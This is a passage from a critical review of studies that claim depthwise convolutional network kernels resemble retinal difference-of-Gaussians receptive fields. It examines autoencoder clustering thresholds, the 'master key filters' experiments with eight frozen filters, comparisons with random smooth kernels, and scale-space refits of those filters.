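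The claim also does not cover the depthwise networks' patch layer, which has Gabor-like kernels, or vision transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks. Transformers combine information from different positions through attention, whose weights the network computes anew for each image, so they have no fixed spatial kernels of this kind to cluster.

### A one-number code for a million kernels

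*Neural Echos* left its third group unexplained. To sort the rest, Babaiee and colleagues assembled more than a million 7×7 kernels and more than a million 5×5 kernels for *Unveiling the Unseen*, again from networks trained on ImageNet. They began with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. When they plotted ConvNeXt's 7×7 kernels along the top three directions, distinct clusters appeared, and four were especially clear.

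The main analysis used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. It went as follows:

1. Subtract each kernel's average weight from all its weights, so that they sum to zero. Then divide by the kernel's length (the square root of the sum of its squared weights), so that every kernel has length 1.
2. Train an encoder to reduce each kernel to a single number between 0 and 1, and a decoder to turn that number back into a kernel. The training rewards a high cosine similarity between the original and the reconstruction.
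3. Feed the decoder 500 evenly spaced numbers and lay the resulting kernels side by side. They form a spectrum of shapes, arranged by code.
4. Look at the spectrum and label its most prominent intervals by hand.
5. To classify a kernel, generate 10,000 reconstructions from numbers between 0 and 1 and find the closest one. If its cosine dissimilarity (1 minus the cosine similarity) is below 0.3 for 7×7 kernels, or 0.2 for 5×5 kernels, assign the kernel to that part of the spectrum.

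Babaiee and colleagues encoded each kernel as a single number because this made the spectrum easy to draw and label, although a longer code would have reconstructed the kernels more accurately.

Babaiee and colleagues labeled ten patterns. Two are the round on-center and off-center shapes, which they identify with the DoG and its negative. Two are crosses, one with a high center and one with a low center. Four are first derivatives, horizontal and vertical in both polarities, and the last two are second derivatives. The autoencoder didn't fit 3×3 kernels well, so they returned to k-means with ten groups for those kernels and again found on-center, off-center and first-derivative shapes in MobileNetV3.

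Babaiee and colleagues call the method unsupervised, which is accurate for the autoencoder but not for the labels. A person decided where "on-center" stops on the spectrum and what to call each shape. The reference shapes come from the decoder, which learned them from the kernels, rather than from the DoG formula. A kernel labeled "on-center" is close to a decoder output that looked like a DoG to Babaiee and colleagues. They don't report how close that output is to an actual DoG, for any choice of widths.

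Mean-centering makes the difference-of-Gaussians label even harder to interpret, because it gives every kernel some negative weights, including a plain Gaussian blob that had none. When Lindeberg and colleagues summarized the same clustering a year later, they described the patterns as resembling Gaussians and their derivatives and did not mention differences of Gaussians. Both descriptions are compatible with the mean-centered kernels that the autoencoder received.

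### What a threshold of 0.3 lets through

*Unveiling the Unseen* describes kernels below the dissimilarity threshold as classified "with high accuracy". For 7×7 kernels, the threshold is 0.3, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.7. A kernel can therefore pass when its reference shape accounts for only about half (0.7² = 0.49) of the variation among its weights. The stricter threshold for 5×5 kernels requires 64%.

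Pure noise would still almost never reach a cosine similarity of 0.7. If the weights of a 7×7 kernel were independent random numbers, its similarity to any given shape would typically be about 0.14 in magnitude. The high percentages therefore rule out that the kernels are mostly noise.

Smooth kernels, by contrast, can vary in only a few ways. If every kernel were a random mixture of three patterns (a round bump, a left-right edge and an up-down edge), with no proportion more likely than any other, the kernels would form a continuous cloud without clusters. Scaled to unit length, they would be spread evenly over a sphere. Six reference shapes, one for each pattern in each polarity, would still classify about 90% of them at a threshold of 0.3, because each shape covers 15% of the sphere and the six regions barely overlap.

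The decoder's spectrum contains more than six shapes, so it could cover a featureless cloud of kernels even better. The clusters in the principal component plot suggest that ConvNeXt's kernels don't form such a cloud. The share of kernels below the threshold adds little to that evidence.

### How many kernels pass, and in which layers

In a ConvNeXtV2-tiny trained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of the dataset, 98.16% of the kernels matched one of the patterns. The share was 98.20% for the same model with larger input images, 95.21% for ConvNeXt-tiny, and only 56.64% for the ConvMixer in the main comparison. These shares count every pattern, including crosses and edge-like derivatives, so they don't measure how many kernels resemble a ganglion cell's receptive field.

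ConvMixer's kernels look like noisy versions of the same shapes, and Babaiee and colleagues suspect that the threshold excluded many of them because of this noise. The starting weights also matter. When a ConvMixer's kernels were initialized as DoGs, crosses and derivatives, 96% of them passed the threshold after training.

Babaiee and colleagues conclude that more accurate networks generally have more classifiable kernels, and suggest a link to a network's ability to generalize to new images. This holds for some comparisons between families, such as ConvNeXtV2 and ConvMixer. Within each family, their own appendix shows the share falling as networks get larger. These are the percentages for networks trained on the standard ImageNet with ordinary-sized images:

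| Family | Tiny | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 | 97.3 | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 95.2 | 93.6 | 91.3 |
| HorNet | 80.7 | 72.9 | 68.6 |
| MogaNet | 80.8 | 70.2 | 58.5 |

The data don't support a general rule that better networks have cleaner kernels. Larger networks are usually more accurate, but only 82.1% of kernels passed in the largest ConvNeXtV2, "huge", which classifies 86.3% of images correctly, compared with 83.0% for the tiny one. More training data doesn't have a consistent effect either. It raised the share of kernels that passed from 90.8% to 96.6% in ConvNeXtV2-large, but in ConvNeXt-tiny the share was 95.2% with the standard dataset and 88.1% with the larger one.

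Babaiee and colleagues examined individual layers more closely in a ConvNeXtV2 with 6,624 depthwise kernels. Across the whole network, round on-center and off-center kernels were the most common, followed by crosses, first derivatives and then second derivatives. Round kernels dominated the early layers. They and first derivatives became less common with depth, while crosses became more common, and almost all the recognizable kernels in the last layer were crosses.

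This order somewhat supports the retinal comparison, because the round shapes are most common in the layers closest to the image. However, the comparison gets worse in deeper layers, and a single percentage for the whole network does not show this decline.

Layer 14 of HorNet-tiny is an exception to the trend. It had few or no recognizable kernels, although the layers on both sides of it looked normal. The larger HorNets have no such layer. Babaiee and colleagues investigated but could not find the cause.

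### Crosses and squares

A cross kernel has a strong middle weight and four arms that run along the rows and columns of the grid. Babaiee and colleagues say that its mathematical form is unknown to them, and offer an approximation:

exp(−x²/2σ²) + exp(−y²/2σ²)

The first term is a vertical ridge and the second a horizontal one, each running the full length of the grid, and they add up where they cross. Multiplying the two terms instead would give a round Gaussian. With σ between 0.4 and 0.8 grid steps, the sum looks much like the learned crosses, but the learned ones have more weight at the center.

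This shape has no agreed retinal counterpart. The standard DoG is round, and even the irregular fields that Kuffler mapped did not have four arms aligned with a grid. The alignment with rows and columns suggests that the pixel grid, or perhaps the many horizontal and vertical lines in photographs, contributes to the crosses. One fairly easy test would be to train the same network on rotated photographs and check whether the arms rotate too.

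Crosses may also be less distinct from the round kernels than their separate labels suggest. The ConvNeXtV2 networks fall into two sets, of 11 and 7, with different proportions of patterns. When Babaiee and colleagues merged on-center kernels with on-center crosses, and off-center kernels with off-center crosses, the difference between the sets disappeared. Apparently the sets differ only in how often crosses take the place of round kernels. That could mean the two shapes do similar work, or that the hand-drawn boundary between them on the spectrum is somewhat arbitrary.

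The merged on and off groups were also about equal in size, which is what chance would produce if the choice of sign is close to arbitrary. Polarity matters less in ConvNeXt than in the retina. A ganglion cell can't fire at a negative rate, so an on cell mainly signals increases in light and an off cell decreases. In ConvNeXt, a depthwise kernel's output can be negative, and only a normalization step comes between it and the next pointwise convolution. Reversing the signs of a kernel and of the weights applied to its output would therefore leave the network's behavior almost unchanged.

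The square kernels are odder, with a solid block of high or low weights instead of a small center. They appear in almost all the networks with 5×5 kernels, mostly in just one or two layers. The block is off-center, toward the upper left or lower right of the grid. Within a given network, blocks of both polarities tend to be near the same corner.

Babaiee and colleagues suggest that a larger block can't fit properly in the middle of a small grid with an odd number of rows. To see whether the squares were an accident of one training run, they trained EfficientNet-B4 twice for 50 epochs (passes through the training images) from different random starting weights. Both runs produced a pattern across layers similar to the fully trained public version's. So the architecture or the training procedure reliably produces the squares for reasons that have nothing to do with eyes, and a similar explanation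 could hold for the round kernels.

### Kernels trained on small datasets

The patterns don't appear in every depthwise network. In *Neural Echos*, Babaiee and colleagues found no clear center-surround groups when they clustered kernels trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes. They attributed this to the small images and few classes.

For *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee and colleagues trained a ConvMixer on CIFAR-10 and, separately, on just ten classes of ImageNet. They ran the ImageNet training for 200 epochs without regularization (measures that discourage a network from memorizing its training images) so that the network would overfit. Neither run produced clear patterns in the kernels. They take this as a hint that DoG-like kernels come from a broad understanding of images and not from memorization.

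This is some of the most useful evidence in either paper on where the shape comes from. If the 7×7 grid or the training algorithm were enough to produce the shape, it should appear with any dataset. Its absence suggests that the images matter, or at least their number and variety.

An earlier paper, *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters* (Trockman, Willmott and Kolter, 2022), studied how the weights of depthwise kernels vary together and found a great deal of structure in ConvMixers trained on CIFAR-10. Neighboring weights tended to rise and fall together, and weights near the middle varied more than those at the edge. Networks trained on ImageNet had a similar structure with finer detail. This is compatible with the finding of "no clear patterns", because statistics over thousands of kernels can clearly show a tendency that noise hides in each one. But that finding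 doesn't show that the kernels were random.

Differences in set-up could also be responsible. Trockman and colleagues cut the CIFAR-10 images into patches of only one or two pixels. Babaiee and colleagues don't report the patch size for their CIFAR-10 runs, but in another experiment they used 14-pixel patches with the same ConvMixer. Patches of that size would reduce a 32-pixel image to a 2×2 grid. Most of a 7×7 kernel would then lie outside the image and receive no training signal.

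Regularization usually includes weight decay, which shrinks weights that training doesn't reinforce. Without it, the random starting values may have remained in the overfitted network's kernels and hidden any pattern there. Repeating the ten-class run with weight decay would help show whether the patterns were absent or only hidden.

### The case for a retinal resemblance

None of these problems makes the observation trivial. Training started from random kernels and optimized them only for tasks such as labeling photographs, not for center-surround shapes. Different research groups designed the architectures, yet the shapes appear in almost all of the depthwise ones, at kernel sizes from 3×3 to 9×9 and in layers from early to quite deep. They are visible in the raw samples without clustering.

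Babaiee and colleagues also followed a ConvMixer through its first 50 epochs of training. The recognizable patterns emerged gradually, starting with the on-center shape. So the shape comes from training and isn't left over from the starting weights.

Babaiee and colleagues found that, in the best cases, a few shapes account for more than 90% of a network's depthwise kernels. Most of these shapes belong to one mathematical family, the DoG and its derivatives, which vision scientists already used to describe cells in the retina and cortex. A match with a whole family is harder to dismiss than a match with one round blob, because many processes produce round blobs.

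The raw weights also provide a little support. For each pattern in ConvNeXtV2, Babaiee and colleagues plotted the distribution of total kernel weights without mean-centering. The totals for first-derivative kernels centered on zero, as the formula requires. Those for on-center and off-center kernels mirrored each other, with higher totals for the on-center kernels. This matches ganglion cells in one respect, since their total weight also has the same sign as the center, but plain blurring kernels would fit the result equally well. Plotting the outer weights separately from the central ones would have distinguished the two explanations, and the data needed were already available.

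Both papers represent the biological side of the comparison with only the DoG formula and drawings made from it, and neither uses recordings or published parameters from ganglion cells. In the DoG given in *Neural Echos*, the positive and negative weights cancel exactly, which was not the case in any of Enroth-Cugell and Robson's 21 cat cells. A kernel could therefore match this formula perfectly and still have the wrong surround strength for a retina.

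Kernel size further limits the comparison, since a 7×7 grid is too small for a smooth version of a typical ganglion cell's surround. Babaiee and colleagues also examined one network with much larger kernels, RepLKNet-XL, which uses 27×27 grids. They found DoG-shaped kernels there too, especially in the early layers, but the pattern occupied only a small area in the middle of the grid. They show selected examples and don't give widths. The widths would be useful because a surround that stays narrow when it has room to spread would be closer to Marr and Hildreth's engineering filter than to most measured cells.

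### The missing comparison with random smooth kernels

An obvious control is to run the same clustering on random kernels that are smooth and concentrated in the middle. If these also split into high-middle and low-middle groups, and most passed the 0.3 threshold, the clusters would reflect little more than smoothness and central weighting. If far fewer passed, the claim about shape would be much stronger. The 14 appendices of *Unveiling the Unseen* cover crosses, squares, overfitting and other topics, but not this comparison. *Neural Echos* doesn't include it either.

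The closest substitute is the work of Trockman and colleagues, who wanted better starting weights for depthwise kernels and made no claim about the retina. They wrote down a rule for drawing random kernels that have the statistical structure of trained ones. If Z is a Gaussian with its peak at the middle of the grid, and p and q are two positions measured from the middle, the rule sets the covariance of the weights at p and q to

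½[(Z(p) + Z(q))·Z(p − q) − Z(p)·Z(q)]

The factor Z(p − q) makes nearby weights similar, and the factors Z(p) and Z(q) make weights larger near the middle. The subtracted term pushes weights on opposite sides of the middle toward opposite signs.

When p is the middle of the grid, the covariance between the middle weight and the weight at q is ½Z(q)², which is never negative. So the other weights form, on average, a Gaussian bump of the same sign as the middle weight, with no opposing surround. Individual draws deviate from this average, often in a lopsided way that resembles a first derivative.

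With k set to 3 and weights scaled to 0–1, k-means would probably sort many of these kernels into a high-middle group and a low-middle group, much like those in *Neural Echos*. This is a prediction from the formula, not a result, and the formula isn't fully independent of training, because Trockman and colleagues designed it after inspecting trained kernels. Still, it doesn't require a surround that opposes the center.

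They also gave a ConvNeXt-Tiny random smooth kernels drawn from the rule, froze them, and trained the rest of the network on ImageNet for 50 epochs. It reached 75.2% accuracy, compared with 76.0% when the kernels were trained as usual and 64.2% when they were frozen at ordinary, unstructured random values. The gap between frozen smooth kernels and trained ones was larger in a smaller network, ConvNeXt-Atto, which reached 64.5% with the former and 70.0% with the latter.

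In the larger network, smoothness and central weighting account for most of the difference between unstructured kernels and trained ones. The exact shape of the trained kernels, including any opposing surround, added less than one percentage point in that network and more than five in the small one.

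## Replacing thousands of kernels with eight

The clustering studies didn't settle whether the shapes in deep layers are specific to those layers, or to ImageNet. Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* that the shapes are general. They proposed that some sets of filters suit all kinds of visual data, and that depthwise kernels tend to converge to such a set whatever the dataset, task or architecture. In 2025 they narrowed the set to eight filters, one of which they called a difference of Gaussians.

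If they are right, a retinal-looking filter is one of the very few filters a depthwise network learns, and that would need explaining. Most of their evidence, however, comes from holding kernels fixed while training everything else, and networks can do surprisingly well with many kinds of fixed kernels.

### Moving frozen kernels between networks

The common view that deep layers specialize comes in large part from an experiment by Yosinski and colleagues (2014). They copied the first layers of one trained network into a second, froze them, and trained the rest of the second network on a dissimilar task. Accuracy fell further the more layers they copied.

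Babaiee and colleagues repeated this with ConvNeXt-Tiny, splitting ImageNet into man-made and natural objects and copying only the depthwise kernels. A network trained normally on the natural objects reached 86.9% accuracy, and so did one with every depthwise kernel copied from a network trained on the man-made objects. Shuffling the copied kernels across the layers lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Using only the kernels from the first three layers, repeated through the other fifteen, did not lower accuracy. Those three layers contain 288 of the network's 6,624 depthwise kernels.

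So a kernel's shape doesn't restrict it to a particular depth. The same kernel can evidently be used on channels that carry quite different information, which is a problem for any claim about function based on shape alone.

The contrast with the 2014 result is weaker than it looks, because Yosinski and colleagues froze regular convolutions, which mix channels as well as filter spatially. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, the depthwise kernels contain about 325,000 weights and the pointwise layers of the blocks contain about 26 million, so freezing all the depthwise kernels leaves almost 99% of the blocks' weights free to adapt to the new task. When Babaiee and colleagues froze all 49 convolutional layers of a ResNet50, which uses regular convolutions, it kept 92.5% of its accuracy, and smaller ResNets kept less.

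Freezing the pointwise layers instead lowered accuracy, even when the frozen weights were the network's own. Babaiee and colleagues suspect an optimization problem, since layers trained together can be hard to separate, and they don't conclude that pointwise layers are specialized. That is fair, but it leaves the generality claim unsupported for the pointwise layers, which hold nearly all the network's weights.

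They also moved kernels between datasets, using the small ConvNeXt-Femto. As a baseline, each network got back its own trained kernels, frozen, and trained its other weights again. The table gives the change in percentage points from that baseline when the kernels came from another dataset, with the largest source on the left:

| Target (baseline) | ImageNet | Food | Sketch | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Pets | Flowers |
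|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food (87.3%) | +0.3 | – | −1.2 | −3.7 | −5.5 | −9.1 | −8.2 |
| Pets (52.4%) | +3.6 | +9.5 | +11.5 | +4.4 | +7.6 | – | −7.2 |
| Flowers (69.1%) | +4.1 | +2.5 | +2.3 | +4.2 | +2.7 | −0.1 | – |

Kernels from larger datasets mostly helped networks trained on smaller ones, even when the images had little in common. Kernels learned from photographs of food improved recognition of cat and dog breeds by 9.5 points. Babaiee and colleagues conclude that variety in the training images makes kernels more general.

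But the right-hand side of the table contradicts the hypothesis as worded. If kernels converged to the same set regardless of the dataset, those trained on about 2,000 flower pictures would have worked on food too, but they lowered performance by 8.2 points. Convergence apparently needs enough data, which fits the earlier failure to find clear patterns in kernels trained on CIFAR-10. Dataset size doesn't fully explain the results either, since kernels from ImageNet, by far the largest source, helped on Pets less than those from Food or Sketch did.

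Some of the gain on small datasets does not depend on where the kernels came from. The Pets network reached 36.3% with normal training. It reached 52.4% when it kept the kernels from that training and its other weights were retrained from scratch on the same images.

Kernels also worked across architectures. With ImageNet kernels from a network of the same design, ConvNeXt-Femto reached 56.0% on Pets. With kernels from HorNet-Small, whose blocks are quite different, it did 7.3 points better. When the source had a different number of channels, Babaiee and colleagues stacked all its kernels and took as many as they needed from the beginning, which assigned kernels to channels more or less arbitrarily. The transfer still worked, which suggests that the overall mix of kernels matters more than which channel gets which.

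### From 50 candidates to eight

In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee and colleagues asked how few distinct kernels a trained network can manage with. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They trained an autoencoder on 7×7 kernels, as in the clustering study, and decoded 50 evenly spaced codes into 50 candidate filters.
2. They replaced each trained kernel f with the closest available a·f′ + b, where f′ is a candidate, a is a number that scales it, and b is a number added to all 49 weights.
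3. They removed the candidate whose absence lowered accuracy least, and repeated this until none remained.
4. They took the ten best candidates, added four similar ones around each, and ran the removal again on the enlarged set.

"Closest" means the smallest sum of squared differences between weights. If f′ has an average weight of zero and a length of 1, then b is the average weight of f, and a is the dot product of f′ and f. The unexplained fraction of f's variation is 1 minus the squared cosine similarity after mean-centering. The closest candidate is therefore the one with the highest absolute cosine similarity to the mean-centered f.

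In ConvNeXtV2-Tiny, accuracy hardly changed until about ten candidates were left, and the curve bent sharply at around eight. The second search also ended with eight filters, and a search on the smaller ConvNeXtV2-Pico found a similar set. The results below are accuracies on ImageNet, in percent, without any retraining after the replacement:

| Network | Trained kernels | Original | 50 evenly spaced | 10 evenly spaced | 8 from the search | 8 random |
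|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-Pico | 2,944 | 80.3 | 75.0 | 23.4 | 73.1 | 0.1 |
| ConvNeXtV2-Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0 | 75.4 | 1.0 | 76.7 | 0.1 |
| ConvNeXtV2-Huge | 49,632 | 86.3 | 84.0 | 2.0 | 82.8 | 0.1 |
| HorNet-Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3 | 79.4 | 66.3 | 76.0 | 1.0 |

The network still classifies most images correctly when scaled and shifted copies of eight kernels replace its thousands of original ones. This is impressive because the later layers had learned to work with the exact outputs of the originals.

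With random filters, the ConvNeXtV2 networks do no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Babaiee and colleagues rely heavily on this result as a sign that their eight filters are special. But if the random weights were independent of each other, the best of eight random filters would typically account for less than a tenth of the variation in a trained kernel. Replacing kernels with such poor matches amounts to deleting them, and without retraining, the network would fail whatever its original kernels looked like.

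The column for ten evenly spaced candidates is better evidence. All ten have shapes typical of trained kernels, yet ConvNeXtV2-Tiny falls to 1.0% with them, so the choice of shapes matters a great deal. The eight also seem somewhat tuned to the family they came from, since HorNet-Tiny does better with 25 evenly spaced candidates (78.3%) than with the selected eight, whereas every ConvNeXtV2 network does worse with the 25.

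The number eight depends on the rules of the search. A filter and its sign-reversed copy count as one because a can be negative, but rotated copies count separately. Four of the eight are the same small pattern pointing in four directions, and two more are another pattern in two orientations. If rotated copies counted as one, there would be four filters.

### The one difference of Gaussians

Babaiee and colleagues describe the eight as follows:

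| Filters | Description | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | difference operators | a strong weight one step from the middle and a weaker one of opposite sign beside it |
| 5–6 | first derivatives of a Gaussian | a positive and a negative lobe, side by side or one above the other |
| 7 | difference of Gaussians | a positive middle and a slightly negative surround |
| 8 | Gaussian | a positive middle and weaker positive neighbors |

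The specific comparison with ganglion cells therefore depends on Filter 7. Lindeberg and colleagues matched each of the 6,624 kernels in a trained ConvNeXtV2-Tiny to the closest of the idealized versions of the eight filters. About 63% matched the Gaussian, 14% matched Filter 7, and 23% matched the six derivative-like filters. In the clustering study, round on-center and off-center kernels were the most common patterns in a network with the same number of kernels, and Babaiee and colleagues identified them with the DoG. Many of those kernels would now count as Gaussians.

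In the published weights, the difference between the two labels is small. Filter 7 has a middle weight of 0.98, and its other 48 weights lie between 0 and −0.07. A kernel that merely copies its input, with a 1 in the middle and zeros elsewhere, has a middle weight of 0.99 and other weights of −0.02 after the same mean-centering and scaling. The cosine similarity between this kernel and Filter 7 is 0.99. Filter 7 differs from the plain copy by a faint ring of weights from −0.04 to −0.07, mostly above, below and diagonally from the middle.

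Filters 7 and 8 have a cosine similarity of about 0.91. The clustering study accepted matches for 7×7 kernels at similarities as low as 0.7, so by that standard either filter could count as a match for the other. They differ mainly in the four weights next to the center, which are about +0.15 in Filter 8 and slightly negative in Filter 7.

A faint ring doesn't rule out a retinal comparison, because a typical ganglion cell's receptive field, scaled down to a 7×7 grid, would also be one large number surrounded by small ones of the opposite sign. But a kernel that copies its input has the same pattern once its mean is subtracted, so only the base level of the weights could distinguish the two.

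### What a free offset leaves open

The term b adjusts the base level. The published weights of Filter 7 sum to roughly zero because the decoder was trained on mean-centered kernels. Adding 0.07 to every weight removes all the negative values and turns the filter into a blur with a strong middle. Subtracting 0.02 instead makes the surround outweigh the center. Both results match Filter 7 perfectly under the rule a·f′ + b.

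A match therefore does not indicate a kernel's surround strength or total weight, two of the three numbers that should agree with recordings from ganglion cells. The trained networks still contain this information, since b is each kernel's average weight. Plotting a and b for the kernels that matched Filter 7 would show how many have an opposing surround.

### On-center and off-center as one filter

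When a is negative, an on-center filter becomes an off-center one. This doesn't matter in the search, because the next pointwise layer multiplies the channel's output a·z by a weight w, so the result depends only on the product of w and a.

This stops being true if a nonlinear function comes in between. A rectifier, for example, passes positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. For z = 5, an on-center channel would pass on 5 and its off-center counterpart 0, and no later weight could turn that 0 back into −5. A network with rectified channels needs both kinds to keep the whole signal, which it can recover by subtraction:

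max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z

Ganglion cells can't fire at a negative rate, so the retina uses both on and off cells to do what a single channel can do in ConvNeXt.

Whether a network resembles the retina in this respect depends on its design:

- ConvNeXt and ConvNeXtV2 have only the normalization step, which subtracts the average over the channels at each position and divides by their spread. Reversing one channel among hundreds barely changes these two numbers.
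- HorNet multiplies the depthwise outputs by other channels before the next pointwise layer. Reversing a depthwise output reverses the product, and the pointwise weights can undo that.
- MobileNetV3, EfficientNet and ConvMixer apply a nonlinear function directly after the depthwise convolution, so an on-center kernel and its reverse do different things there.

Babaiee and colleagues trained their eight-filter networks using only the ConvNeXt and HorNet designs, where a filter's sign hardly matters. In a ConvMixer or EfficientNet, a set chosen without regard to sign might need as many as sixteen filters. Those networks would also be better for finding a real parallel with on and off cells, e.g. by checking whether training produces filters in matched pairs.

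### Training with the eight frozen

In the next experiment, Babaiee and colleagues fixed every depthwise kernel to one of the eight filters, with no scale factor, and left only a bias term trainable. They then trained the networks for 300 epochs with the usual settings. Some of the ordinary ConvNeXtV2 networks in the comparison were first pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images.

| Network | Ordinary training | Ordinary training after pretraining | Eight frozen filters |
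|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-Pico | 79.7% | 80.3% | 80.2% |
| ConvNeXtV2-Tiny | 82.5% | 82.9% | 82.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-Base | 84.3% | 84.9% | 84.6% |
| ConvNeXtV2-Large | 84.5% | 85.8% | 85.4% |
| HorNet-Tiny | 82.3% | – | 81.8% |

Babaiee and colleagues describe this as training from scratch, which would make 82.5% the natural comparison for the Tiny network. But they don't explain how they assigned filters to channels. When Lindeberg and colleagues ran a version of the experiment, they took each channel's filter type from a fully trained network and initialized all the other weights from a pretrained one. If the original runs did the same, 82.9% is the fair comparison, and the network benefited somewhat from earlier training.

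Lindeberg and colleagues averaged three runs of each kind and got 82.70% with the eight filters frozen and 82.79% with ordinary training. The ordinary runs varied by about 0.09 points, as much as the gap between the two averages. Their study is the closest thing to a replication so far, though two of its three authors belong to the original team. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment or tried the eight filters on newer architectures.

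The trainable bias is more seriously ambiguous. Babaiee and colleagues derive it from the b in a·f′ + b, which is added to all 49 weights of a kernel. If that is the bias they train, every channel can learn how much of a uniform 7×7 blur to mix in, so the network really has a ninth filter. But "bias" in a convolutional layer normally means a constant added to the output. With that kind of bias, the total weight of Filters 7 and 8 would stay near zero throughout training, and even the "Gaussian" would have a broad negative surround that cancels its center. The network would then do far more center-surround filtering than you would expect from the labels.

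On small datasets, the eight filters did better than ordinary training, and sometimes much better. The figures are for ConvNeXt-Femto:

| Dataset | Training images | Ordinary training | Frozen ImageNet kernels | Eight frozen filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 96.9% | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| STL-10 | 5,000 | 80.4% | 83.2% | 83.1% |
| Pets | 3,680 | 36.3% | 56.0% | 66.4% |
| Flowers | 2,040 | 66.0% | 73.2% | 77.7% |

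The eight filters also beat the complete set of ImageNet kernels on Pets and Flowers in three other sizes of ConvNeXt. Babaiee and colleagues infer that the eight capture fundamental patterns that apply to any visual task.

A more mundane explanation is that a few thousand images are too few to learn good kernels from, so starting with any reasonable kernels helps. The Pets network's 16-point gain from just getting its own kernels back supports this, as does work by Trockman and colleagues. Using random smooth kernels as trainable starting values raised ConvNeXt-Tiny's ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 77.1% after 50 epochs, but only from 79.7% to 79.8% after 150, by which time the network without them had learned kernels that were about as good.

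### How far random filters get

High accuracy with frozen filters is not strong evidence for the eight, because networks often don't need good spatial filters. Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, froze the spatial filters of ResNets and ConvMixers at their random starting values and trained the channel mixing. The networks came close to the accuracy of fully trained ones, and the gap closed as the ResNets got wider. Training the spatial filters and freezing the channel mixing worked far worse. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *Rethinking 1x1 Convolutions*, found that some networks with frozen random filters could outperform normally trained ones.

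A pointwise layer computes weighted sums of filter outputs, and a weighted sum of filters on the same input is itself a filter. A 3×3 filter has nine weights, so nine linearly independent random filters are enough to build any other 3×3 filter. Cazenavette and colleagues used nine random filters per channel in their ResNets, so in principle their pointwise layers could have reconstructed whatever filters ordinary training would have found.

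ConvNeXt can't do this so easily. Building an arbitrary 7×7 filter takes 49 independent filters on the same input, but a depthwise layer in ConvNeXt applies just one to each channel. As Lindeberg and colleagues point out, the pointwise layer then combines outputs from different inputs, not the filters themselves. Larger random kernels should therefore hurt performance more, as Gavrikov and Keuper found. This fits the results of Trockman and colleagues, in which ConvNeXt-Tiny lost about 12 points with unstructured random kernels but less than one with smooth ones.

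In some ConvMixers, smooth random kernels that are never trained work as well as trained kernels. A 24-layer ConvMixer with 1,024 channels reached 74.3% accuracy after 50 epochs with fixed smooth random kernels, and 74.2% when it started from ordinary random kernels and trained them. *Spatial filters in neural network models of visual cortex* also uses fixed filters. It describes a network that learns only how to combine preset wavelets (small, localized waves) and models visual cortex about as well as a conventionally trained network.

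Babaiee and colleagues never trained a network with random filters to compare with the eight. They tested random filters only without retraining, when the filters were almost certain to fail. So the 82.7% result shows that eight filters of this kind are sufficient for ConvNeXtV2-Tiny, but not whether eight others would have done as well.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the choice of kernels matters. When Cazenavette and colleagues used the same nine random filters for every channel, accuracy dropped a lot. Uniform blurs did worse still, and filters that only copy their input failed almost completely. A small shared set is thus a handicap if its filters are arbitrary. Smooth random kernels also lowered the accuracy of the small ConvNeXt-Atto by more than five points, whereas the eight kernels lowered that of ConvNeXtV2-Pico by at most 0.1. However, the two experiments differed in network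 size and training length.

The missing comparison is to train ConvNeXtV2-Tiny for 300 epochs with eight smooth random filters, assigned to channels by the same procedure. This would take little compute relative to what the team has already done. Training with seven filters, leaving out Filter 7 (the DoG), would be even more useful for the retinal question. The greedy search showed that a network can't easily lose one of the eight when its other weights stay fixed. But Filters 7 and 8 are so similar that leaving out the DoG might barely affect a network that could adapt its other weights.

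### Universal kernels and universal features

The master key hypothesis resembles an older idea in interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues proposed that different networks learn analogous features and circuits, even for different tasks, a speculative claim they called universality. A feature is something a unit detects, such as a curve, and a circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. Their evidence included curve detectors found in several image networks.

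Eight kernels that recur in every depthwise network would be a striking regularity, but at a lower level than the one Olah and colleagues had in mind. The feature a unit detects depends on its kernel and its input, and the input depends on all the earlier channel mixing. Two networks could therefore use the same eight kernels to detect entirely different things. Conversely, a network with frozen random kernels may still learn curve detectors, because its pointwise layers can build similar features from different kernels.

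In the experiments on moving kernels, depthwise kernels moved freely between networks while the pointwise weights adapted to each new task, and frozen pointwise weights did badly even in the network they came from. If universal features exist in these networks, much of what defines them must be in the pointwise weights. Testing for them would mean comparing what the units of separately trained networks respond to, which can't be determined from the shapes of their kernels.

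## Refitting the eight filters as Gaussians and sharpening filters

Babaiee and colleagues named their eight filters by eye, comparing pictures of the weights with pictures of standard functions. For Filter 7, which they called a "difference of Gaussians" (DoG), they drew the Ricker wavelet, which is a Laplacian of Gaussian with its sign reversed. Lindeberg and colleagues fitted formulas from scale-space theory to the published weights. They model Filter 7 as a sharpening filter, which copies its input and exaggerates the edges, rather than as a DoG.

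Filter 7 was the only one of the eight that suggested ganglion cells in particular. If an ordinary image-processing operation describes it just as well, its shape alone is no reason to interpret it in terms of the retina.

### From four requirements to the Gaussian

Scale-space theory starts from a design problem: how should the first stage of a vision system blur an image to bring out coarser structure, before anyone knows what the image will be used for? Lindeberg (2026), in *An axiomatic theory of spatial and spatio-temporal receptive fields*, lists four requirements, apart from technical conditions:

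1. The blur is linear, so that the first stage makes as few irreversible decisions as possible.
2. It treats every position in the image alike.
3. Blurring by one amount and then by another gives the same result as a single, larger blur of the same kind.
4. More blur never creates structure. A bright spot may fade but must not get brighter, and a dark spot must not get darker.

The first two requirements make the blur a convolution. The third rules out many familiar kernels. Averaging over a square fails, for example, because doing it twice gives weights that fall off from the middle instead of equal weights over a larger square.

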